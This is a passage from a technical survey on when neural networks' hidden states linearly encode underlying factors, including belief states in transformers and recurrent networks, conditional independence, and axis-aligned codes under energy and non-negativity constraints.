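For example, suppose a network with two units has h = (s₁, s₂) and predicts three symbols, with readout weights (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0, 0) for C. The log-odds of A against C are s₁, and those of B against C are s₂. The skewed code from the toy case, h̃ = (s₁ + s₂, s₁ + 2s₂), gives the same predictions with weights (2, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). So the predictions can be identical whether the network has one factor per unit or skewed units, but they rule out codes that no matrix can unmix. If the network only had to predict A or C, its predictions would determine s₁ but wouldn't constrain the rest of the hidden state.

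To test the theorem, Roeder and colleagues compared separately trained networks by finding the linear maps that made their hidden states correlate most strongly, then averaging the correlations. In a simulation with two hidden dimensions and 18 classes, two networks with different random starts converged to nearly the same hidden states, up to a linear map, after about 4,000 training steps. For networks trained to match image patches, the similarity rose with the amount of data and the size of the network. Across four GPT-2 language models, the final layers were more similar than three earlier layers were, as the theorem would suggest, since the readout acts only on the final layer.

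These similarities are imperfect, and the theorem assumes that predictions match exactly. In a related setting, where a model fills in masked parts of its input, Cai and Shi (2026) show in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* that a nearly optimal loss can leave large errors in the learned distribution.

### From predictions to factors

The theorem relates networks to each other, and two networks could agree while both encoded something other than the factors. To apply the theorem to the factors, Zhou and Klindt assume that the input determines the factors and that the true class probabilities have the form of a softmax readout, p(y | z) = softmax(Wz), where z is the vector of factors. The factors then replace the second network's hidden state in the theorem, and W replaces its readout.

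The number of effective factor dimensions is the rank of W after subtracting the average row from every row. (The subtraction removes anything that shifts all the log-odds scores equally, which has no effect on a softmax.) If the network has at least this many hidden units, every network with the lowest possible cross-entropy has a hidden state of the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W and Uν(z) = 0.

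Here U is the network's readout matrix, Az is a linear mixture of the factors, and ν(z) is whatever else the hidden state contains. With enough units, some network can reproduce the true probabilities exactly, so every network with the lowest loss must do so too. The log-odds argument then applies. This result holds for any distribution of the factors that varies in every direction, however strongly the factors are correlated.

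If the class probabilities depend on two factors only through their sum, s₁ + s₂, the factors form one effective dimension, and training need not make either one readable separately. The theorem also requires the factors to affect the log-odds linearly. If the log-odds depend on s³, training makes s³ linearly readable, and a linear probe for s will recover s only partly. The theorem therefore describes the variables that enter the log-odds linearly, which may not be the ones an analyst is looking for.

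Class probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem, because a softmax only approaches them as its weights grow without limit. Their log-odds are infinite, so they don't show how far an input is from the boundary between two classes.

The same reasoning works for regression, without the logarithms. In *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023) consider a network that predicts several numerical targets, each a different weighted sum of the factors. An optimal network recovers the factors up to an invertible matrix if it has one unit per factor and there are as many targets with linearly independent weights as there are factors.

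### Fewer units than effective dimensions

With too few units, no network can match all the log-odds, and the best compromise is usually nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt prove this by contradiction. Suppose the best network had a linear code, h = Az. Because there are fewer units than effective dimensions, many different factor values give a hidden state of zero. The network assigns every class the same probability for all of these values, although the true probabilities differ.

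If the code were optimal, no small change to the hidden state at any of these points could reduce the loss. With u_y for the readout weights of class y, w_y for the corresponding row of W, and ū for the average of the readout weights, this requires

Σ_y (u_y − ū) exp(w_y·z) = 0

at all of these points. Along a line of such points, each exponential generally grows or shrinks at a different rate, so they can cancel only if every coefficient is zero. All classes would then have the same readout weights, and the network would always predict equal probabilities. Zhou and Klindt show that some other linear code does better than that, which contradicts the assumption. The result is generic, meaning that it can fail for special choices of W, and it requires factors that vary continuously over some region.

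They tested the threshold with 8 effective dimensions and 64 classes. They trained linear encoders and nonlinear encoders with three hidden layers, using the true class probabilities as targets. Each encoder had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 output units, and the tests covered three distributions of the factors with ten random seeds. With 2, 4 or 6 units, the nonlinear encoder had the lower error in every setting, and the gap narrowed as the number of units approached 8. With 8 or 10 units, both types reached nearly zero error.

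This supports the claim that linear codes are suboptimal below the threshold, but the sweep compares only prediction errors, not how well a linear probe can read the factors from the nonlinear codes. The earlier limit on the average R² of linear readouts, which is 0.5 with 4 units and 8 uncorrelated factors, still holds for nonlinear codes. Only a linear code reaches this limit, so a nonlinear code that improves predictions is less linearly readable than the best linear code.

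### The part of the state that the readout ignores

Large networks often have the opposite problem. Their readout uses only a small part of the hidden state. For example, if a GRU with 1,024 units predicts one of 30 symbols, its log-odds depend on at most 29 dimensions of the hidden state, so at least 995 dimensions have no effect on the current prediction.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, extend the result of Roeder and colleagues to such networks, including pairs with different numbers of units. They identify the subspace spanned by the hidden states and the subspace spanned by the differences between readout weights. Only the part of the hidden state that contributes to products between vectors in these two subspaces affects the predictions. Two networks make the same predictions exactly when these parts have the same dimension and are related by invertible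 linear maps, with matching maps for the readouts. The rest of the hidden state can be distorted arbitrarily without changing the predictions. This version also suits the four GPT-2 models, because they differ in width.

In a feedforward classifier, the loss does not constrain the ignored part, ν(z) above. It could contain a factor, a nonlinear function of several factors, or nothing useful. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, constructs a model that predicts the next token as well as possible while the ignored part of its state follows a random walk. Running a learned transition forward on its own outputs makes the error in the state grow in proportion to the number of steps, but this error does not show up in the next-token loss.

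A recurrent network can use the part of its hidden state that the readout ignores to store information for later outputs. Suppose a network reads s₁ and s₂ and must report s₂ only when a cue arrives. Until then, the readout can ignore both factors. When the cue arrives, the network has to move s₂ into a direction that the readout uses. The network must therefore retain s₂ until the cue, but the format in which it stores s₂ depends on which updates it can perform.

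Predictions constrain how the hidden state represents information if every update is affine in that state: hₜ = Dₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ, where Dₜ and bₜ depend only on the current input. For any fixed continuation of the sequence, the later state is a fixed matrix times the current state plus a constant, so the later log-odds are weighted sums of the current units plus a constant. If two such networks make the same predictions after every possible continuation, and these sums together depend on every direction of both hidden states, then an affine map relates the two states, including the parts that don't affect the current prediction.

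This argument fails for a GRU, whose gates and candidates depend on its hidden state. Later log-odds can be nonlinear functions of the current state, so a GRU could store the product code (s₁, s₁s₂) during the delay and recover s₂ by multiplication when the cue arrives. A linear probe for s₂ would have an R² of 0 before the cue and could have an R² of 1 after it.

Marconato and colleagues study a similar situation in language models, where a question follows a passage of text. The model has a linear property if, in the directions that matter for the answer, its state after the question is an affine function of its state before it. A linear probe can then predict the model's answer before the question appears. They prove that networks with the same predictions either all have this property or all lack it, provided that the directions involved, both before and after the question, lie in the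 visible part of the state. A recurrent network that keeps the relevant information in the ignored part does not meet this condition, so two networks with the same predictions might differ in whether they have the property.

### Reading factors from noisy evidence

So far the input has determined the factors exactly, but a recurrent network often has to estimate them from a series of noisy observations. Vafidis and colleagues study this case with a task from neuroscience. In each trial, they draw a point x* with D coordinates, each uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. At each of 20 steps, they add new Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 to every coordinate of x*, then pass the result through a fixed random nonlinear network before giving it to the recurrent network. After the last step, the recurrent network must report which side of each of several boundaries x* lies on. With two coordinates,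 the boundaries are straight lines.

An optimal network outputs the correct probability of "yes" for each question, given everything it has observed. Vafidis and colleagues prove that if there is noise and at least D of the boundaries have linearly independent directions, these probabilities determine μ, the best estimate of x*. μ is the average of the noisy copies before scrambling.

The proof works like locating a phone from its distances to several towers. After t observations with noise of standard deviation σ, the estimate μ has a standard error of σ/√t in every direction. If μ lies at a signed distance k from a boundary, the probability that x* is on the positive side is

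p = Φ(k√t/σ),

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below v. Since Φ is strictly increasing, the probability reveals the distance, k = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p). For a boundary c·x = b, where c has length 1, the distance is also k = c·μ − b. Each question therefore gives one linear equation for μ, and D independent equations determine it.

In the experiment, the standard error after 20 observations is 0.2/√20, or about 0.045. Suppose the boundaries are the two coordinate axes, and the network outputs a probability of 0.87 that the first coordinate is positive and 0.13 that the second is. Its estimate must then be close to (0.05, −0.05). If it output only one of these probabilities, the other coordinate could have any value.

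Without noise, the network would output 1 for every point on the positive side of a boundary, so its outputs would carry no information about distance from the boundary. The softmax theorem fails for a similar reason when class probabilities are 0 and 1. In both cases, a network can have perfect accuracy without encoding the factors linearly, because the constraint on the hidden state comes from the need for correct probabilities.

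### How linear is the estimate?

The theorem so far shows only that μ is some function of the hidden state. Linear readability comes from the readout, which computes each probability by applying a logistic function to a weighted sum of the network's units. The weighted sum therefore equals the log-odds of "yes". The logistic function closely resembles Φ with a rescaled argument, so the log-odds are roughly proportional to the distance from the boundary. Solving the linear equations then gives μ as an approximately linear function of the hidden state.

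The approximation is very good for the probabilities, but less so for the log-odds of points far from a boundary:

| Distance from the boundary, in standard errors | Probability of "yes" | Exact log-odds | Linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 3.76 | 3.40 |
| 4 | 0.99997 | 10.36 | 6.80 |

Four standard errors are 0.18 here, and most points in the unit square are more than that far from any particular line. At such distances, large changes in the log-odds barely affect the loss, and a trained network may match neither column. With many lines, every point is close to some of them, which may be one reason additional questions help.

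More noise has a similar effect, because it widens the region in which the probabilities are informative. When Vafidis and colleagues trained networks with more noise and tested them with the usual amount, linear probes generalized better. Networks trained on three questions with more noise could match networks trained on twelve questions with less, although their training accuracy fell to just over 90%.

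### What the trained networks learned

Vafidis and colleagues trained LSTMs, small GPT-2 transformers and simple recurrent networks with 64 ReLU units. Linear probes on the simple recurrent networks had a median R² of 0.97, or 0.96 on a quadrant of the plane left out of the fit.

The noise limits how well any network can estimate the point, so even a perfect probe would score below 1. Each coordinate has a variance of 1/12, and the average of 20 observations has an error variance of 0.04/20 = 0.002. The highest possible R² is therefore 1 − 0.002 × 12, or about 0.976. So the networks came close to the optimal estimate, and a linear probe could read nearly all of it.

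The result also held for the other architectures. LSTMs, the only gated recurrent networks in the study, performed best overall, while transformers already did very well with two questions. In tests with more coordinates, probes did badly if there were fewer questions than coordinates. Transformers performed almost perfectly as soon as the numbers were equal. Simple recurrent networks improved more gradually when there were many coordinates, so the theoretical minimum was not always enough for them.

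The simple recurrent networks stored their estimate in a two-dimensional sheet of nearly stable states. With no further input, the hidden state stayed close to its place on the sheet, and new evidence moved it along the sheet. A network trained without noise did not develop such a sheet. This suggests how a recurrent network can hold several factors in memory and keep them linearly readable despite its nonlinear update.

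In simple recurrent networks, the probes for the two coordinates became nearly orthogonal only when there were many more questions than coordinates. In transformers, they were already nearly orthogonal when there were as many questions as coordinates. Vafidis and colleagues prove that the directions become orthogonal when there are many randomly chosen boundaries. Their proof treats the list of log-odds, one per question, as the state, whereas in the experiments a readout matrix computes those log-odds from 64 hidden units.

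A network's outputs do not determine the angles between directions in its hidden units. In the three-symbol example, the skewed code gave the same predictions as a code with orthogonal directions. The theorem alone therefore does not explain the right angles in the trained networks, which are evidence about the solutions that training finds.

Units that respond to both coordinates appeared in transformers and recurrent networks. In the simple recurrent networks, only about 10% of the units were active at a time, so sparse activity alone did not give each factor its own unit.

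### Correlated factors

The proof for noisy evidence does not assume that the coordinates are independent. To test how far this holds in practice, Vafidis and colleagues trained networks on 24 questions with correlated coordinates, then tested the probes on points spread evenly over the whole square. Performance hardly changed up to a correlation of 0.97, but dropped sharply at a correlation of 1.

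A rough calculation suggests why the network can still handle a correlation of 0.97. If each coordinate keeps its original spread, the part of one coordinate that the other does not predict has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is larger than the standard error of 0.045 after 20 observations. The network can therefore still detect independent movement of the two coordinates, which it must do to answer many of the questions. At a correlation of 1, every training point lies on a single line, so no question can separate the coordinates.

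As shown earlier, linear ICA can fail on correlated factors even when the mixing is linear. Training on classification can therefore explain linear readability in this case, while ICA cannot.

The choice of outputs matters more than the correlation. In another experiment, Vafidis and colleagues gave a network two tasks but asked for only one at a time, with an input that identified the current task. One task was to decide which coordinate was larger, and the other was whether their sum was positive. The network formed a separate line of stable states for each task, apparently tracking the difference for the first and the sum for the second, and the researchers could no longer decode both coordinates from its hidden state. Because the input identified the task, the network could discard information that the task didn't require.

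Alternating between groups of questions does not always have this effect. One network alternated between batches with straight boundaries and batches with curved ones, answering many questions at once in each. Its median R² was still 0.97 within the probe's training region and 0.94 outside it. In these batches, the network needed both coordinates to answer all the questions.

### Removing the remaining mixture

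Training on prediction or classification can explain why correlated factors are linearly readable, as long as the outputs depend on them in enough different ways. It does not explain why a factor would have its own unit, or show which weighted sums of units recover the factors. An analyst can find those sums with a linear probe if labels are available, and otherwise needs further assumptions about the factors.

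If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, linear ICA can recover them. The analyst should first use the readout weights to project the hidden state onto the directions that the readout uses, because the rest of the state may depend nonlinearly on the factors. If the projected state has as many dimensions as there are factors, it is an invertible linear mixture of them, and Comon's theorem applies.

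Zhou and Klindt give conditions under which the network itself removes the mixture. The factors must be non-negative and, within each class, independent and exponentially distributed, with the same entropy in every class. All classes must be equally common. The network must have exactly as many units as factors, and its activities cannot be negative. Training must reach the lowest possible loss with the smallest average squared activity that allows it. The total variance within classes is also fixed, so that the network cannot simply shrink all its activities.

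Under these conditions, each unit carries one factor, because mixing factors takes more energy. If a unit carries z₁ + z₂, its average squared activity includes the average of 2z₁z₂, which is positive for non-negative factors. This term is absent when separate units carry z₁ and z₂.

Zhou and Klindt trained feedforward networks with five factors and 100 classes. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, only 3 of 10 runs reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million training steps. With the strongest weight decay they tried, all 10 did. The signs of the factors mattered more than the signs of the units. When they flipped the factors' signs at random, so that positive and negative values were equally common, the MCC fell to 0.05. When they instead allowed the units to be negative, it was still 0.97. The theorem does not cover a GRU, whose activities can be negative, although energy costs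 may also favour separate units in recurrent networks.

Sparsity offers another way to separate the factors, even when they outnumber the effective dimensions. Suppose at most k factors are active at a time, and the true class probabilities depend on the factors through a matrix that maps no nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero. The matrix then never maps two different sparse sets of factor values to the same output, since their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries. The earlier mixture x₁ = s₁ + 2s₃ and x₂ = s₂ + 2s₃ meets this condition for k = 1. Zhou and Klindt prove that the matrix A learned by an optimal network has the same property, provided there are at least as many units as effective dimensions. Anyone who knows A can therefore recover all the factors from the visible part of the hidden state by finding the sparsest solution.

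The test used 16 factors, 8 effective dimensions and 8 units. Ordinary linear probes reached an average R² of about 0.5, the highest that 8 units allow for 16 uncorrelated factors. Sparse regression with a known matrix A recovered the factors almost perfectly, so the network had retained the information. Recovering the factors without knowing A was much harder. Dictionary learning reached an MCC of about 0.86 when one factor was active at a time, and did notably worse with two or three.

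Chen and colleagues use differences between tasks instead of sparsity. In their model, each factor is a cause of the target in some tasks and an effect in others. After training the network on all the tasks, they freeze it and fit a second model that estimates each factor's role in each task. Under their assumptions, this reduces the unknown matrix to a reordering and rescaling of the factors. The analyst needs to know each example's target and task, but doesn't need labels for the factors.

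## Do hidden states separate factors that are conditionally independent?

A network that predicts a sequence often cannot determine the values of the hidden factors. At best it can track how probable each value is, and these probabilities make up its belief. If it stores a separate belief about each factor, an analyst can read the factors separately, even when they are correlated in the data. Separate storage loses no information if the factors are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the observed tokens, learning more about one factor would not change the probabilities of the others.

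### A belief as a point in space

Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. In state A it always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B it either emits a 1 and stays in B, or emits a 0 and returns to A, with equal probability.

A predictor sees only the 0s and 1s. A 0 shows that the source has just returned to A, so the probability b that it is in B is 0. After a 1, the new value is

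b′ = (1/2) / (1 − b/2) = 1/(2 − b).

The numerator is the chance that the source emits a 1 and ends in B, and the denominator is the chance that it emits a 1. With successive 1s, b rises from 0 to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, reaching n/(n + 1) after n of them. The chance that the next symbol is a 0 is b/2. Each belief is a point on a line between 0 and 1, and each new symbol moves the belief to another point.

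With more hidden states, let η be the row of their probabilities. For each token x, let T_x be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the chance that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. The new belief is

η′ = ηT_x / (ηT_x**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of x. Since the entries of η add up to 1, a belief over d states has d − 1 free numbers. With three states, it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty.

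A recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must keep all the information in its belief that matters for future tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) derives this from earlier work on optimal prediction. Two histories may give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later tokens, and a network that gave both histories the same hidden state could not tell them apart afterward.

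Even so, the network need not store probabilities. In the two-state example, a unit could hold b, the count n, or log n, and any of these would be enough for perfect prediction. A linear probe could recover b perfectly only if the unit held b itself. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) constructs recurrent networks that store logarithms of probabilities. If the hidden process moves through its states in a fixed cycle, each observation multiplies the probabilities by known factors. This adds known amounts to their logarithms, so a linear network can track them exactly. The belief is then a softmax of the hidden state, which a linear probe can only approximate.

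### Do trained networks store beliefs linearly?

Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. An observer's possible beliefs about which state the process is in form a fractal in a triangle. They fitted a linear map from the transformer's residual stream, the vector it passes from layer to layer, to the correct belief. The fractal appeared in a plane within the 64-dimensional stream. It emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

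For Mess3, the next-token probabilities already determine the belief, so the researchers also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Many of its 36 beliefs give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true ones with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions, but only when the probe used all the layers together. The researchers also cite a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without a linear code for the belief, so the task doesn't require the linear code found in trained networks.

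The result extends to gated networks, at least for one process at a time. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and tanh networks on four processes. The recurrent networks had four layers of 64 units. For every architecture, a linear map plus a constant recovered the belief from the combined layers, with much lower error than in untrained networks. In the LSTMs, the cosine similarities between decoded beliefs matched those between the true beliefs with an R² of at least 0.99. They used only one random seed, and each network learned a single process, so the experiments did not test whether hidden states separate independent factors.

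Other training objectives can make a network keep only some beliefs. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) reports that as recurrent networks learned to estimate the value of actions, their hidden states became more informative about the beliefs that mattered for good decisions and less informative about the others.

### Storing several beliefs

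Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ask how a network stores beliefs about several factors at once. Their smallest example combines two sources like the one above. Each token stands for a pair of symbols, one from each source, and the predictor sees only the token. There are four joint states, so a joint belief has three free numbers. But the two beliefs b₁ and b₂ are enough, because multiplying them gives every joint probability:

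| Latest pair of symbols | b₁ | b₂ | Both in A | Only second in B | Only first in B | Both in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

The general condition is that each token's matrix is a tensor product, T_x = P_x ⊗ Q_x. This means that every entry of T_x is an entry of P_x, which describes the first factor, times an entry of Q_x, which describes the second. If the belief is a product η₁ ⊗ η₂ before the token, then

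(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(P_x ⊗ Q_x) = (η₁P_x) ⊗ (η₂Q_x).

The probability of the token splits into two terms in the same way, so the new belief is also a product. A network that starts with a product belief can therefore update each part separately at every step.

The network can store the factors in orthogonal subspaces of its hidden state, which takes Σ(dₙ − 1) dimensions, where dₙ is the number of states of factor n. A joint code takes (Πdₙ) − 1 dimensions. Two two-state factors need 2 dimensions when stored separately and 3 when stored jointly. Five three-state factors need 10 and 242, and ten need 20 and 59,048.

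A linear probe cannot distinguish the two codes. In the small example, the joint code stores b₁, b₂ and the product b₁b₂, up to a linear map. A linear probe can read both b₁ and b₂ from it, since each is the sum of two joint probabilities. An analyst has to count dimensions and measure angles to find out which code a network uses.

A network can store factors separately without giving each one its own unit. A belief over three states, for example, spans a plane, which may lie at any angle to the unit axes. Whether factors align with single units depends on other conditions, such as range independence, which requires every combination of the factors' extreme values to occur.

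### How this differs from the independence in ICA

ICA assumes that the sources are independent across the whole dataset. Conditional independence means that the factors are independent given the tokens the predictor has seen, and either kind of independence can hold without the other.

Suppose a visible signal is −1 or +1, and two hidden factors each equal it with probability 0.9, with independent errors. The factors have a correlation of 0.64, which violates ICA's assumption that they are independent. But given the signal, one factor provides no further information about the other. Conditional independence therefore allows correlated factors, as long as their dependence comes entirely from something the predictor receives as input.

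Suppose two fair coins are independent, and a predictor observes only whether they match. Each coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails, but the value of one now determines the other. A network that stored only a separate probability of 1/2 for each coin would lose the information about whether they match. The coins satisfy ICA's independence assumption, but they are not conditionally independent given the observation.

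The difference also matters to an analyst who wants to separate the stored beliefs without labels. If the factors evolve independently, so do the beliefs about them. Independent subspace analysis could then, in principle, find each factor's subspace from hidden states taken at the same step. If the factors influence each other through the tokens, the beliefs will generally be dependent across sequences. The network may still store them in separate subspaces, but a search for independent directions is not guaranteed to find those subspaces.

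### Five factors hidden in one token

To test the theory, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues combined three Mess3 processes with two copies of a process called Bloch Walk. No model with finitely many hidden states can generate Bloch Walk, but the same update formula works with a vector of three numbers, two of which are free. Beliefs about Bloch Walk are points in a disc instead of a triangle. Mess3 has three symbols and Bloch Walk has four, so the five processes have 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations of symbols. Each combination became one token, with nothing in the data to show that it consists of five parts. A start-of-sequence token brought the vocabulary to 433.

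A four-layer transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream was trained to predict the next token in eight-token sequences. Linear maps recovered all five beliefs. At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance in the final layer. This number fell below 10, then settled at 11. Transformers with 480 dimensions also stayed close to the separate code, which suggests that the result doesn't only reflect a lack of space. A joint code would need 135 dimensions to reach 95%, more than the smaller transformer has.

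Part of this result follows from the softmax readout. When factors are independent, the log-probability of a token is a sum of one term per factor. A factor with three symbols adds at most two dimensions to the log-odds, and a factor with four symbols adds at most three, so the log-odds of a perfect predictor span at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions. By linear identifiability, the part of the final state that the readout uses varies in at most 12 dimensions too, apart from the effect of a normalization step before the readout. In these processes, each factor's belief corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities of its next symbol, so the network doesn't have to store anything that the current prediction doesn't use. The experiment therefore shows that the final state contains little beyond what that prediction uses, but it is a weak test of whether networks tend to store factors separately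 when the readout doesn't favor it.

The token embeddings, the vectors the network assigns to tokens before any other processing, are better evidence because they are farthest from the readout. After training, the embedding matrix had only about 12 substantial dimensions, which grouped the tokens by the individual factors' symbols.

### Are the subspaces orthogonal?

To find each factor's subspace, the researchers varied that factor's symbols and kept the other four factors' sequences fixed. They subtracted the mean activation for each set of fixed sequences and found the main directions in which the remaining activations varied. They then compared the five factors in two ways.

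The five factors needed a total of 14 dimensions when measured separately and 12 when combined, so their subspaces share few directions. This does not show that the subspaces are orthogonal, because two lines at 10 degrees to each other also span two dimensions.

The other comparison measured the overlap directly, as the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces. For the planes spanned by each factor's two main directions, the overlap started high and fell markedly during training for all ten pairs of factors. This is good evidence that the planes became nearly orthogonal. Like the results from the networks that Vafidis and colleagues trained, this result describes the solutions that training finds.

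In another experiment, the factors formed a chain in which the symbol from one factor changed the dynamics of the next. This made the factors dependent, but they were still conditionally independent given the tokens. Linear maps again recovered all five beliefs, and the number of dimensions fell to about 10. This supports the claim that separate storage does not require independent factors. However, the method of varying one factor at a time does not work when the factors influence each other, and the researchers report no orthogonality test for the chain.

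### Breaking conditional independence

The researchers also passed the tokens of the five independent factors through a noisy channel, which replaced a fraction ε of them with random tokens. The factors still evolve independently, but the predictor can't determine which tokens were replaced, and this makes its beliefs about the factors dependent.

For example, suppose a predictor assigns probability 0.8 to the latest token being genuine. If the token is genuine, two factors are both in state A. If it isn't, each is in state B with probability 1/2, independently. Each factor is then in B with probability 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1. But both are in B with probability 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05, five times the 0.01 expected if the factors were independent. Learning that one factor is in B would rule out a genuine token and raise the probability that the other is in B from 0.1 to 0.5.

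A network with separate beliefs loses this information and predicts less well. The transformers still first compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, at every noise level up to ε = 0.5, and expanded them only later. The final activations differed little from those without noise up to ε = 0.05, but from 0.1 upwards they took up more dimensions as the noise increased.

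Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards storing factors separately, even when this makes them somewhat less accurate. The order of learning fits this conclusion, but it could have a simpler cause. The separate beliefs may account for most of the possible improvement in the loss, in which case the transformer would learn them first even without such a bias. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

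### Beliefs and factors in natural text

The evidence from more realistic text is weaker. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, steered a language model along one of eight directions while it wrote, with the active direction moving step by step around a ring. A small transformer trained on this text had a linearly readable belief about the active direction, with an R² of 0.49. A control transformer, trained on text in which the active direction jumped at random among the same eight, scored 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the score comes from recognizing the active direction, and only about 0.08 from learning the ring.

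*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for beliefs in large pretrained language models. Only one group of features had support from both prediction and intervention on the activations.

Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, tested separation directly, but on quantities that the text determines rather than on beliefs. They wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. They used the middle layers of ten language models to decode how many sentences had passed since each kind of switch. For each count, they found the plane containing the average hidden state for each value, removed that plane from the hidden states, and trained a new decoder.

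| Count decoded | Above-chance accuracy lost on removing its own plane | Lost on removing the other plane |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences since language switch | 84% | 1.6% |
| Sentences since topic change | 57% | 2.8% |

The counts are therefore largely separable, but the planes are not orthogonal. The smaller angle between them averaged 53.9 degrees, against 79.7 for unrelated planes. The topic count was also hard to decode, with an accuracy of 40–53% where chance is 33%. Moving a hidden state from one language count to another changed the decoder's prediction, but had no consistent effect on the model's output that was specific to that count.

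### Recurrent networks

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues also trained two-layer tanh networks and LSTMs on the five independent factors. Linear maps recovered all five beliefs in every network, but the match in dimension was only partial:

| Network | Units per layer | Dimensions for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 32 | About 10 |
| Tanh | 64 | About 16 |
| Tanh | 256 | No figure given; closer to the separate code than to the joint one |
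| LSTM | 32 | More than 10; similar to a tanh network of about twice the size |

The network with 32 tanh units most closely matches a separate code, but this is weak evidence for separate storage because neither 32 nor 64 units could have held a joint code. A joint code needs about 135 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance. Only the network with 256 units had room for the full joint code. It did not appear to use that code, but its variance was more spread out than it would be with a purely separate code. The LSTM's variance was already spread out at 32 units.

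A network could use the extra dimensions to store a curved function of a single belief, such as b₁², which keeps the factors apart, or products such as b₁b₂, which mix them. Counting dimensions does not distinguish these cases, but varying one factor at a time could. The direction that carries b₁² would appear only when the first factor varies, whereas the direction that carries b₁b₂ would appear when either does.

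The researchers report results for this test, the dependent chain and the noisy channel only for transformers, and they did not train any GRUs on the five factors. So there is no evidence yet on whether recurrent networks keep correlated factors in separate subspaces, or whether they learn separate beliefs first when conditional independence fails. Riechers and colleagues showed that a GRU can store one belief linearly, but not that it can keep several beliefs separate.

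## When does a single unit carry a single factor?

A network can store each factor in its own direction and still spread every factor over all its units. Units specialize only if something makes the unit axes better than other directions. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, point to two properties of biological neurons: their activity cannot fall below zero, and it uses energy. In an artificial network, ReLU units and a penalty on squared activity have the same effects. Zhou and Klindt's axis-alignment theorem relies on the same two conditions.

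In the first theorem of Whittington and colleagues, the factors s are independent, and each has mean zero, the same variance and a range from −a to a. The hidden state is h = Ms + b, where M is a matrix of weights and b contains one bias per unit. No unit's activity may go below zero, and the variances of the units must add up to a fixed total. Among all such hidden states, in those with the lowest average squared activity, each unit carries at most one factor.

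The proof compares biases. A unit's average squared activity is its variance plus its squared mean. The total variance is the same for every candidate, so only the means matter, and the mean of unit j is its bias bⱼ. This bias has to offset the lowest value that the unit's weighted sum can take. Because the factors are independent, they can all reach their worst values at once, so

bⱼ = a(|Mⱼ₁| + |Mⱼ₂| + …).

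Squaring this gives the squared weights plus a cross term, such as 2a²|Mⱼ₁||Mⱼ₂|, for every pair of factors. The variance constraint fixes the total of the squared weights. The cross terms are all zero only if each unit has at most one nonzero weight.

Under this theorem, the network can drop factors, since one unit carrying one factor could supply all the variance. In a second theorem, a linear readout must reconstruct the observations x = Ds exactly, and the total size of its weights is fixed. If the columns of D are orthogonal and equally long, each unit in an optimal linear code again carries at most one factor, and every factor appears in at least one unit.

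Whittington and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on orthogonal mixtures of six independent factors. Each unit carried a single factor only when the networks had all three of non-negative activity, an activity penalty and a weight penalty. In deeper ReLU networks whose inputs were cubes of the original mixtures, the early layers mixed the factors and the later layers separated them.

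### A nonlinear code can be cheaper

The published version of the second theorem contained an error, which Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted. The result holds only if the hidden state is a linear function of the factors, and the corrected paper gives a counterexample. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

Four units hold the positive parts of u, −u, v and −v. Subtracting the second unit from the first gives u, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives v, so a linear readout can recover both factors exactly. The average squared activity is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with the same readout size, yet every unit responds to both factors.

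Four units that hold the positive parts of s₁, −s₁, s₂ and −s₂ would also have an average squared activity of 2/3. The energy penalty is therefore the same for a code that mixes the factors and one that separates them. ReLU networks can compute both codes, so the case for specialization in these networks depends on experiments.

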